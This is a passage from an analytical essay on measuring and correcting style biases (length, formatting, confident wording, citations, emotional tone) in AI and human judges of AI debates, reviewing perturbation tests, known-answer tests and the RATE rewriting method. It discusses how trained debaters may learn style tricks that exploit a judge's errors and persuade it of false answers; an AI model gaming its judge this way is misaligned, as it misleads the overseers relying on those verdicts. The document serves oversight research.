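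But when a judge sees a story only through quotations, a longer argument can supply more of the evidence the judge lacks. Length is then probably a better sign of truth than when the judge has the same material as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in earlier experiments shrank when judges could read the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage came from finding evidence and not from checking arguments better.

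Selecting questions can create a similar mismatch. Rahman and colleagues screened out claims whose wording gave away the answer. That makes sense for a test of debate, since judges shouldn't be able to guess from phrasing, but the remaining questions can't be used to measure how often wording favours the truth in ordinary use.

Reporting accuracy separately for each row of the example's table would partly answer the objection, because readers could then weight the rows by whatever shares they thought realistic. Averages can also hide large changes in opposite directions. When Rahman and colleagues replaced the two debaters with a single AI adviser, overall accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 it fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, while among sceptical judges it rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. The drawback of separate reporting is that some rows may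 contain few debates. If style favours the wrong side in 10% of 400 debates, that row has only 40, and an accuracy of 55% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Experimenters can avoid this by constructing equal numbers of debates for each combination of style and truth.

The shares for uncheckable questions are unknown, but a method from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggests a way to estimate them. They work out what fraction of a model's answers are correct from the fraction an AI judge accepts and the judge's error rates on labelled examples. Applied to debates in which one side has the better style, their formula gives the fraction $r$ in which that side is right:

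$$r=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Here $p$ is how often the judge picks the better-styled side, which anyone can count without knowing the answers, and $r$ is how often that side is right. The known-answer test gives the judge's accuracy when the better-styled side is right ($q_1$) and when it is wrong ($q_0$). In the invented example, $q_1$ is 0.90 and $q_0$ is 0.55. If the judge picks the better-styled side in 83.6% of new debates, $r$ is about 86%. The adjustment helps only when $r$ is below 60%, so it should stay off.

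In simulations by Lee and colleagues, this formula stayed unbiased when the fraction of correct answers differed between the labelled examples and the new ones, while three other corrections based on labelled data did not. But it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and harder questions could change them. Suppose the judge relies more on style when questions have no known answers, and is right 95% of the time when style favours the truth and 40% when it doesn't. If the better-styled side is right in half of those debates, the formula would put that share at 72%. Developers might then leave out an adjustment that would have helped.

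Because debaters change during training, developers also need to repeat the known-answer test. At regular intervals, they can have the current debaters argue questions kept out of training, then re-estimate the style coefficients and compare raw and adjusted accuracy in each row. They can't reuse old debates, which contain only the earlier debaters' habits. Kenton and colleagues similarly tracked the judge's MCC on half of their problems, which they had set aside.

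Kenton and colleagues' results also give some reason to expect a repeated test to be informative. Performance on new problems stayed closer to performance on the training problems when rewards came from an AI judge than when they came from the correct answers. The researchers suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, a test on some problems should reveal tricks that work on others. However, all the problems were mathematical, and the researchers warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning on subjective questions. For such tasks, they suggest replacing known answers with a stronger AI judge that is kept out of training. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not a bias that both judges share.

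## Padding, reformatting and added confidence as tests

A perturbation test needs no answer key, so developers can run it on questions that known-answer tests leave out. The tester takes two arguments that a judge has already compared, changes the style of one while trying to keep its content the same, and has the judge compare them again. If the content is the same, a consistent change in the verdicts must come from style.

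### Making the changes

Here is a short invented argument from a debate about whether a painting is genuine:

> The painting is a forgery. It bears the date 1890, but its white paint contains titanium dioxide, which artists could not buy until the twentieth century.

A fixed template makes the same change to every argument. The simplest way to pad this one is to print both sentences twice, which doubles its length from 26 words to 52. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) similarly pads answers by repeating some of their sentences. Other changes affect only the layout. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges with extra blank lines, spaces and indentation.

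An AI model can pad the argument less crudely. This version also has 52 words:

> The painting is a forgery, a conclusion that rests on a careful and thorough reading of all the evidence. It bears the date 1890, a detail of real importance in any serious assessment of this kind, but its white paint contains titanium dioxide, which artists could not buy until the twentieth century.

Reformatting turns the argument into headings and a list:

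> **Conclusion**
>
> The painting is a forgery.
>
> **Evidence**
>
> - It bears the date 1890.
> - Its white paint contains titanium dioxide.
> - Artists could not buy titanium dioxide until the twentieth century.

Added confidence takes only two more words:

> The painting is unquestionably a forgery. It bears the date 1890, but its white paint contains titanium dioxide, which artists absolutely could not buy until the twentieth century.

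Yin and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B for this kind of rewriting. To make the wording more confident, they told it to use emphatic language, keep the factual claim and add no citations. For formatting, they told it to use a textbook layout and leave any mathematical mistakes uncorrected.

A template is easy to repeat exactly and adds no evidence, but the result can be so clumsy that the judge reacts to the clumsiness. An AI rewrite reads more like something a debater would write, though the model may change more than the style.

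### Measuring the effect

Suppose the tester changes one argument in each of $n$ pairs. Let $p_i$ be the judge's probability for that argument before the change and $p_i'$ its probability afterwards. The two usual measures are the share of verdicts that flip and the mean shift in log-odds:

$$F=\frac{\text{number of flipped verdicts}}{n},\qquad \Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'}-\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right).$$

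A positive $\Delta$ means the change helps the argument that receives it. As with a single verdict, it is best to average the log-odds over both orders before computing $\Delta$.

The share of verdicts that flip depends heavily on how close they were before the style change. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured this in eight typed decision models, which output a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text. In most of their tests, 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Counting flips also misses shifts in probability that leave the verdict unchanged. When the researchers added citations or emotional wording, the typical model had such shifts of more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts, roughly as often as its verdict flipped.

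The mean shift has the opposite weakness, because movements in different directions cancel out. If headings raise the log-odds by 1 in half the pairs and lower them by 1 in the other half, $\Delta$ is zero even though many verdicts may have flipped. It makes sense to report both measures.

Some verdicts would also flip if the judge read the same text again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat. This reduced the number of tests in which the median typed model looked more robust than the median 2026 language model from eight of eleven to three, because the language models had been changing more verdicts by chance.

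Results from Dev and colleagues show how easily noise can pass for sensitivity to style. They had four AI judges grade single texts and counted how often the grade matched the expected one:

| Material | Same text again | Blank lines changed | Spaces added | Indentation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' argumentative essays, graded 1 to 6 | 37.5% | 35.0% | 52.5% | 40.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful content) | 68.2% | 61.7% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
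| FORTRESS (misuse of AI) | 83.3% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 80.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does. But the judges did about as badly on unchanged essays as on reformatted ones, so those scores are no evidence that layout matters. The gaps on HarmBench are larger, but each test used only about ten texts, so they could be due to chance.

### Testing an adjustment

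To test a style adjustment, one applies it to the verdicts from before and after the change and calculates the shift again. An adjustment that subtracts $\gamma z$ from the log-odds leaves a shift of

$$\Delta_{\text{adj}}=\Delta-\gamma\,(\bar z'-\bar z),$$

where $\bar z$ and $\bar z'$ are the average style differences before and after. The result should be close to zero. If it has changed sign, the adjustment has overshot, and judges now penalise the style they used to reward.

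Suppose the painting argument faces an opponent who also uses 26 words. Padding it to 52 raises the normalised length difference from 0 to 0.33. If the judge's probability for it goes from 0.50 to 0.65, the raw shift is 0.62, and the outcome depends on the length coefficient:

| Length coefficient | Remaining shift | Adjusted probability for the padded argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0.62 | 0.65 | padding helps |
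| 1 | 0.29 | 0.57 | padding still helps |
| 1.86 | 0.00 | 0.50 | padding makes no difference |
| 3 | −0.38 | 0.41 | padding hurts |

The coefficient in the last row would give debaters a reason to leave out words, and perhaps evidence. A tester who checked only whether the shift had got smaller would still pass it, because 0.38 is less than 0.62.

As in a known-answer test, the coefficient has to be estimated from other pairs, because estimating it from the pairs in the table would always give 1.86 and a perfect score. The share of flips is a useful second check, because shrinking every probability towards 0.50 reduces the shift without preventing any flips.

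Reworded pairs are good for estimating the coefficient as well as testing it. When Xu and colleagues gave the short and long versions of each text a single shared quality, verdicts that had provided no information about $\gamma$ became informative. Moving $\gamma$ across a range of 2 changed the log-likelihood by 10.8 nats with eight texts in two versions each, and by 172.7 nats with forty. The estimate still depended somewhat on the prior. A weak penalty on large qualities left it within about 0.09 of the value that fitted the verdicts best, but a penalty 25 times as strong pulled it 0.66 away, mostly towards zero. An adjustment based on the more heavily penalized estimate would leave much of the bias in place.

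An adjustment can't respond to a feature it doesn't measure. The confident version of the painting argument has 28 words and no headings, bold type or lists. Against an opponent with 26 words, its normalised length difference is 0.04, so even a length coefficient of 3 subtracts only 0.11. If the word "unquestionably" moves the judge by 0.60, about 0.49 remains after the adjustment. Arena's standard features would do no better, since they count tokens and formatting. None of these counts include blank lines or indentation either. A perturbation test can reveal such a gap only if someone tries the right change, and trained debaters may find a change that nobody tried.

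### Elaboration and filler

A length adjustment treats the two padded versions of the painting argument identically because both have 52 words, but judges may treat them differently. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of equally good answers in which one had extra clauses with no content, and it preferred the elaborated answer in every pair. When they padded answers with obvious filler instead, it penalised the longer one. They conclude that this judge rewards the appearance of substance, not length as such, so their own model includes whether a text has elaboration but not its word count. GPT-4o-mini also preferred an answer with markdown formatting to an equally good plain one in every pair.

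"Padding" therefore refers to two different treatments, and a single length coefficient can't be right for both. Suppose elaboration shifts the log-odds by 1.2 and filler by −0.4, and both raise the length difference by 0.33. A tester who pools the two finds an average shift of 0.4, which gives a length coefficient of about 1.2 (0.4 / 0.33). The adjustment then subtracts 0.4 from both shifts, leaving 0.8 for elaboration and −0.8 for filler. These average to zero, so the adjustment passes the test even though it removed only a third of the elaboration effect and doubled the filler effect.

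This also limits what filler tests can show about a judge. KC tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B on answers padded with repeated sentences. The model chose the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). It may have done well in English because it detected the repetition, so the result doesn't show that it hardly needs a length adjustment. Debaters who want to win have no reason to repeat themselves so obviously.

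Judges also respond differently to the same padding. Lukassen and colleagues used padding that GPT-4-Turbo wrote to fit each answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with this padding, while the language models from 2026 favored answers without it.

### Which side gets the change

Many tests give the persuasive style only to the wrong answer. They can show that a judge makes mistakes, but they are poor tests of an adjustment, because any adjustment that penalises the style will seem to improve accuracy.

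Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, staged one-round debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a language model explained the right answer in a neutral tone. Another defended a wrong one with emotion and complete certainty, and a third copy acted as judge. Five open models took part, with word limits from 30 to 300 that applied equally to both sides. The main measure gives confident mistakes more weight:

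$$\text{weighted error rate}=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if the judge chose the false answer and 0 otherwise. The weight $c_i$ is the judge's stated confidence times the probability it gave its choice, so a confidence of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give a weight of 0.74. For most models, the rate was lowest with word limits of 90 to 120.

The emotive debater always defended the falsehood, so these debates can't show whether the emotion misled the judges or whether they would have believed the misconception however calmly it was put. Separating the two explanations requires debates in which the neutral debater defends the falsehood and the emotive one defends the truth. In the existing debates, always picking the calmer argument would be right every time, so a large enough penalty on emotive wording would make the judge appear perfectly accurate.

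The benchmarks that Yin and colleagues published in October 2026 have the same design, with changes to both answers. For each of three features they made 500 pairs. Wrong answers received invented citations, assertive wording or professional formatting, while the rewriting left the right answers casual, hesitant or plain, and never the other way round. One wrong answer reads "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." (The right answer printed beside it as an example of hesitant wording contains no hesitation at all.)

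These benchmarks fairly test whether a judge will prefer an embellished false answer to a plain correct one. When the wrong answer included an invented citation, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78.8% of the time. Warning it about such citations raised that to 90.6%, and having it criticise its own first verdict raised it to 84.4%. But a judge that always rejected the answer citing a study would score close to 100% without reading the claims. The judge was warned to ignore references, not to penalise them, and perhaps it followed that instruction, but confirming this would require pairs in which the right answer has the citation. Yin and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the same pairs without the embellishments. Some errors may therefore come from gaps in the judge's knowledge, and we can't tell how many the embellishments caused.

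Lukassen and colleagues started from CALM, an existing collection of bias tests in which padding and most citations appear in the worse answer, and added versions with padding or a citation in the better one. Without a citation, the typical typed model chose the better answer 66% of the time. This rose to 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation and fell to 41% when the better answer had one.

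The usual one-sided test would have shown only the rise from 66% to 81%, which looks like good judgment. With both figures one can separate the judge's reaction to the citation from its effect on accuracy. Let $r$ be the change in accuracy when the right answer has the citation, and $w$ the change when the wrong one has it. Then

$$\text{pull towards the citation}=\frac{r-w}{2},\qquad \text{effect on accuracy if both sides cite equally often}=\frac{r+w}{2}.$$

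With $r=-25$ and $w=+15$, citations push verdicts away from the answers that contain them by 20 percentage points and lower accuracy by 5 points. An adjustment for this judge should give credit back to answers with citations. In the one-sided test, such an adjustment would lower accuracy from 81% towards 66% and look like a failure, while a penalty on citations would look like an improvement but make the bias worse. It is less certain that the distrust is a bias, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. The judge might have trusted real ones more.

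Padding the better answer biased all five language models from 2026 but only three of the eight typed models. Lukassen and colleagues count a change as a bias only when it clearly affects more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. The newer language models rate padded answers lower, so a test that pads only worse answers would have made them look more accurate.

Emotional wording had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both answers in each pair were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, so a rewrite that made it less clear may have removed the reason to prefer it.

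One of their controls is worth copying. Besides notes saying an answer's author belonged to some social group, they tested a neutral note saying the author was a software engineer. The neutral note changed about as many verdicts as the others, which suggests the judges were reacting to the presence of a note and not to the group it named. A test of confident wording could include a similar control, such as a rewrite that changes as many words as the confident version without making the argument more assertive.

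### Human judges of detective-story debates

The fullest two-sided test with people is the October 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues. It used four detective stories. For each, an AI model wrote one ordinary debate between a side accusing the culprit and a side accusing an innocent suspect. Altered versions then gave one side one of four techniques: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which here means returning again and again to a fact from the opening. With two sides and two variants of each version, this makes

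$$4\times(1+4\times2\times2)=68\text{ debates.}$$

Every debate had two opening speeches, two arguments and two rebuttals. Liu and colleagues regenerated only the altered side's argument and rebuttal and kept the opponent's speeches word for word. They recruited 400 people and excluded 31, nearly all for reading too fast. Each of the remaining 369 read one debate, but not the story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. A correct choice earned them an extra \$0.50.

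Side A spoke first in every debate. The results were:

| Debate | People | Chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 72 | 70.8% |
| Side A altered | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B altered | 149 | 49.7% |

Liu and colleagues fitted the log-odds of choosing A as $\alpha+\beta X$, where $X$ is 1 if A was altered, −1 if B was altered and 0 if neither was. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.448 and $\beta$ at 0.366. On the probability scale the shift towards the altered side is

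$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(0.448+0.366)-\sigma(0.448-0.366)\big]\approx 0.086,$$

or 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 and a p-value of 0.002. Half the difference between the last two rows of the table gives the same figure.

The results from the unaltered debates fit this pattern less well. People chose A slightly less often when A was altered than when neither debater was, so the apparent effect comes entirely from altering B. Only 72 people read unaltered debates, so that small drop has a margin of error of about 13 points and may be due to chance. Still, the evidence that the techniques helped whoever spoke first is weak.

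Taken separately, none of the techniques had a statistically significant effect:

| Technique | Shift towards the altered side, in points | 95% interval | p after correction for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.21 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.32 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.40 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.40 |

The estimates are all positive and close together, and only 72 to 76 people saw each technique, so too little data is a more likely explanation than no effect. Still, the experiment can't support a separate correction for each technique. A correction for word count would do little about the other three techniques unless they also changed the length.

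The shift did not make people less accurate overall. By the published counts, they picked the culprit's side in 51.4% of unaltered debates and 51.5% of altered ones, because the techniques helped the true side about as often as the false one. Removing the whole 8.6-point shift would therefore have changed individual verdicts but barely affected average accuracy. Removing it would matter for accuracy if dishonest debaters used the techniques more than honest ones, but the study was designed to prevent that.

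The result was similar when people made the correction themselves. Of the 297 readers of altered debates, 88 correctly identified the side that had argued in a biased way when asked afterwards. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). They weren't a random group, so spotting the technique may not be why they resisted it.

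Speaking order seemed to matter more than any technique. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues call this a first-speaker advantage. They balanced the design by having the true side speak first in two stories and second in the other two.

But the same side always opened in a given story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the true side opened, and 51% and 29% in the others. The second pair may just have been harder. However, six AI judges who read the unaltered debates did better on that pair, with 8 of 12 verdicts right compared with 5 of 12 on the first, though these numbers are tiny and the judges were not human. Settling the matter would require running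 the same stories with the other side opening.

The main result is also less certain than its interval suggests, because there are only four stories. The interval comes from resampling the readers, so it reflects how much the result might vary with other readers of the same debates. New stories could produce a larger or smaller shift.

Liu and colleagues also selected the altered debates for their effect. They showed each one to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of rewrites that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary jargon or padding would probably have less effect. A debater trained against an AI judge is selected in a similar way, so the figure may be closer to what trained debaters could achieve.

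The result for extra length is also a problem because the instructions for the longer version called for another supporting reason, with its own facts and an explanation. In Liu and colleagues' example, the short version connects a suspect to the garden by muddy footprints, and the long one adds a broken latch on the rear gate and a sighting of the suspect nearby. Readers who found the longer case more convincing had some reason to, and an adjustment that removed its whole advantage would have made them ignore the added evidence.

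## Whether the content was really held fixed

In a perturbation test, a consistent change in the verdicts can be attributed to style only if the content stayed the same. The longer versions of the detective-story debates contained an extra reason, so their content had changed. Most cases are less clear-cut, partly because "the same content" can mean several things.

### Words, propositions and evidence

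Two versions of an argument may have the same words in the same order and differ only in layout. They may have the same propositions, meaning that they make the same claims and give the same reasons in different words. Or they may have the same evidential value, meaning that they give the judge equally good grounds for believing the conclusion. One can write evidential value as a likelihood ratio:

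$$\frac{\Pr(\text{argument}\mid\text{its side is right})}{\Pr(\text{argument}\mid\text{its side is wrong})}.$$

The probabilities are those that a careful reader with the judge's knowledge would assign. If they were the judge's actual reactions, every shift in a verdict would count as a change in evidence, and no judge could be biased.

A style adjustment should remove only what isn't evidence, so evidential value is the standard that matters. The other two are easier to check, but neither guarantees it. Here is how some changes to the painting argument fare:

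| Change | Same words | Same propositions | Same evidential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put each claim on its own line | Yes | Yes | Usually, though the layout may help the judge check the reasoning |
| Add "so someone painted it years after the date it bears" | No | Yes, in that the step follows from the rest | Only if the judge would have worked it out |
| Add when artists could first buy titanium dioxide | No | No | Only if the judge already knew |
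| Change "probably a forgery" to "certainly a forgery" | No | No | Only if the debater's confidence is unrelated to the truth |

A list can expose an argument's structure as well as change its formatting. In the bulleted version of the painting argument, a judge can see that the conclusion depends on three claims and check them one by one. If the debater had left out the date when titanium dioxide went on sale, the list would have made the gap easier to see. Lists may therefore help sound arguments more than flawed ones. If so, an adjustment that subtracts credit for lists also removes some evidence of which arguments are sound.

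Added explanation is harder to classify because its value depends on the judge. A conservator doesn't need a reminder about titanium dioxide, but a lay judge can't see why the paint matters without one. Debate is meant for judges who know less than the debaters, so added explanation will often be evidence.

Measuring how much information a response contains doesn't show whether an edit removed a step in the argument or only a digression. Hu and colleagues divide a response's quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they measure by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the instruction). Responses full of broad, unrelated details had about the same information mass as ordinary ones but won comparisons much less often.

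### Whether confidence is content

On one view, confidence is style, because a debater can write "certainly" whether or not a claim is true. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists assertiveness, length and formatting among the features that are irrelevant to a judge's task. Its example of assertiveness is "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9", which is false with or without the first word. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) also holds that a fair judge should ignore such wording. Its five AI judges tended to prefer neutral wording to confident wording when they compared responses to instructions, so penalizing confidence would have worsened that bias.

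The opposing position is that a hedge is part of the claim. "The painting is probably a forgery" can be a fair summary of the evidence even if the painting turns out to be genuine, but "certainly a forgery" cannot.

Hedges also carry information if a debater is more confident about true claims than false ones. Suppose half of a debater's claims are true, and it writes "certainly" in 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, and "probably" in the rest. Its "certainly" claims are right 75% of the time and its "probably" claims 33% of the time. A judge who knew nothing else could judge 70% of the claims correctly by accepting the "certainly" claims and rejecting the "probably" ones. If a rewrite changes every "probably" to "certainly", the judge's accuracy falls to 50%.

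Which position is correct can depend on the debater. Confident wording is no evidence if a debater sounds certain about everything, and training to win may well produce such debaters. One can test whether a debater's wording is informative by comparing how often its confident and hedged claims are true on questions with known answers. Without that test, a shift in verdicts after changing "probably" to "certainly" can't be treated as a measure of style bias, because some of the shift may be a reasonable response to a stronger claim.

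### What else an AI rewrite changes

AI models often change more of a text than they are told to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own essays, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

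Some edits altered the reasoning. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, but it wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". The new premise supports the opposite conclusion, yet the essay still concludes that America is not ready. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which could call for changes to claims and evidence and may explain some of the edits. But Abdulhai and colleagues found that emotional wording shifted even more without those comments.

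Rewriting can also change features the tester meant to hold constant. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how AI models rewrite arguments, found that rewrites meant to improve arguments shortened them by about 5% to 37% on average. A rewrite meant to add confidence may therefore also change the length, and the test then can't separate the two effects.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, propose a way to cancel such side effects. They developed it for reward models but note that it extends to judges that compare two texts. In a debate, the score would be the argument's log-odds against an unchanged opponent. To measure the effect of length, for example:

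1. Take a short argument.
2. Have an AI model make it longer and change nothing else.
3. Have the same model make the longer version short again.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the short one's score from the long one's.
5. Repeat with many arguments and average the differences.

When an argument starts out long, the model shortens it and then lengthens the short version again. The short version's score is still subtracted from the re-lengthened version's score, and the original's score is never used.

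To see why this helps, write an argument's score as $g(w)+e$. Here $w$ is 1 for a long argument and 0 for a short one, and $e$ is the effect of everything that rewriting might change by accident, such as typos, grammar and tone. For a short original, the two estimates are

$$\text{single rewrite: } g(1)-g(0)+(e_1-e_0),\qquad \text{RATE: } g(1)-g(0)+(e_1-e_2).$$

The term $e_0$ is for the original, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are for the first and second rewrites. If the original has typos and the model always corrects them, $e_1$ will be higher than $e_0$ but about equal to $e_2$.

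The table shows an invented argument and two real texts from Reber and colleagues:

| Text and feature | Original | Feature switched | Switched back | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented short argument, length | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Film review with typos, starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Short answer about computer drives, length | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

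In the invented case, lengthening the argument raised its score by 1.5, but 1.0 of that remained after the argument was short again, so the extra length can account for only 0.5 of the increase.

The film review comes from an experiment in which the true effect should be about zero, since there is no reason for starting a review with a vowel to change a reward model's score. Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected the typos while changing the opening. The single-rewrite estimate therefore attributed the typos' effect on the score to the vowel, and the error grew as they misspelt more words. A naive comparison of average scores for the two kinds of review had the same problem, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

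Another test used a sentiment classifier, which should respond to how positive a review is and not to its length. Across sets of about 9,100 film reviews, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. As that share rose, the naive estimate of the effect of length changed greatly and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while the RATE estimate again stayed near zero.

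With real reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than the naive comparison did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. In the scores they print for eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum, the average length effect is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE. Eight texts are very few, and the RATE effect could easily be zero, but the gap shows how much a single rewrite can overstate the effect.

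### When the side effects do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction. The typo experiment fits this assumption well, because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it is rewriting.

A debate can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the model lengthens an argument by adding a new reason and shortens it by removing that reason. The long version then always contains a reason that the short one lacks, and RATE counts the value of that reason as an effect of length.

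Something similar happened in one of Reber and colleagues' own examples. When asked to make a text's tone negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it can't do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the tone became positive again. Under RATE, the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites counts as an effect of tone. It is the largest of the ten differences for that dataset's printed examples, and much of it probably arises because the negative version makes the opposite claim.

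The other assumption is that side effects add to the score without interacting with the feature or with the content that stays fixed. For example, the model might make every argument sound more confident, whether it is lengthening or shortening it. If extra length adds 0.8 in log-odds to the score of a confident argument but only 0.2 to that of a hedged one, RATE will give 0.8 even when the original is hedged, because it compares two confident versions.

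Reber and colleagues' experiments suggest a partial check, which is to vary how strongly the feature correlates with another property, such as typos, and see whether the estimate stays the same. Varying the instructions also helps. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) used five prompts for each kind of polishing, so its results depend less on the side effects of any one prompt. Neither check will detect evidence that is always added along with extra length.

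### How large a change the checks could miss

People can compare the versions directly, as they did for *Inside the Unfair Judge*. Six computer science graduate students compared original answers with versions reworded by an AI model, which had changed the verbosity in 250 pairs and the tone in another 250. Three students rated each pair from 1 (the reworded answer is much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equivalent. Overall quality averaged 2.94 for verbosity and 2.97 for tone. For verbosity, 6.3% of ratings were below 3.

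Those averages passed an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. The margin was 0.30 points, or 7.5% of the distance from 1 to 5. The judges used a scale from 1 to 10, on which 7.5% is 0.68 points. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 5.84 to 6.00 when answers became wordier and fell to 5.24 when they became terser. Both changes are smaller than 0.68, so passing the test doesn't rule out a real difference in quality as the cause. (The comparison is rough, because the students rated differences while the judge scored single answers.)

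The ratings are more precise than the margin suggests, with a 95% interval of 2.87 to 3.01 for the verbosity average. But the study made some answers longer and others shorter and reports a single average for both, so that average could be close to 3 even if the students rated the longer versions higher. For example, if the sample was half of each, and the students rated every longer version 0.2 points higher than its shorter partner, the average would be exactly 3.

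An average can also hide a few serious changes. One original answer includes the sentence "Moss and trees are typically found in a forest." The terser version drops "typically". In the scholarly version, moss and trees are "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", which misuses "taxonomically". Neither change matters for the multiple-choice question about where a man is lying, but a change of that size could matter in a close debate.

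The students also rated answers changed only by an added note or citation marker. One note said that only 19% of previous reviewers had rated the response as high-quality. The students considered the versions equivalent, and *Inside the Unfair Judge* concludes that AI judges overreact to such notes. But the students saw both versions and could tell that the answer was the same. A judge who sees only one version, and can't easily check the answer, might reasonably treat the reviewers' opinion as evidence. Showing each person only one version would make the comparison fairer.

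Many researchers rely on spot checks. Reber and colleagues read samples of their rewrites and noticed, for instance, that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. Spot checks can catch common failures like this one but are poor at ruling out rare ones. If someone reads 50 rewrites and finds no changed arguments, the true share of rewrites with changed arguments could still be as high as 6%. If they read only 20, it could be as high as 14%. A check of 50 texts could therefore miss content changes that produce an effect larger than 5 verdicts in 100, Lukassen and colleagues' threshold for a bias.

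Automated filters can cover every pair, but they usually test a weaker condition than equal content. For each feature they studied, Zhou and colleagues started with 500 pairs in which people had preferred one response. Gemini 2.0 Flash reworded both responses. Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing the reworded versions, still chose the response that people had preferred. That left 351 pairs for assertiveness, 304 for formatting and 291 for length.

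The filter may have discarded some pairs that rewriting hadn't spoiled. On a similar set of unfiltered and unaltered pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini matched people's preferences 74% and 73% of the time. If Gemini 2.5 Pro is similar, it would have rejected about a quarter of the pairs even without rewriting. It will also have rejected pairs where the new style led it to pick the wrong response, which are the most useful pairs for a bias test. And a pair could still pass the filter after rewriting had removed most of the better response's advantage. The filter helps keep the answer key valid, but it can't show that the content stayed the same.

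For a separate set of training data, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o both write the biased responses and check that they were still worse than the preferred ones. Another model, Qwen3-235B, agreed with 83.7% of these decisions, which they take as evidence that GPT-4o wasn't just approving its own work. But GPT-4o accepted 88.1% of the responses, so the two would have agreed 79% of the time even if Qwen had accepted the same share at random.

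### Noise that looks like bias

Accidental changes would do less harm if they moved verdicts equally in both directions. In September 2026, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, showed that they can push verdicts mostly one way. The bias in their title is social bias in the text, not a judge's preference for a style. They used 3,822 AI responses to questions about two named people, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. Judges had to say which person the response pointed to, or that it pointed to neither. The researchers then added typos to about 30% of the words and asked again:

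| Judge | "Neither" changed to a person | A person changed to "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

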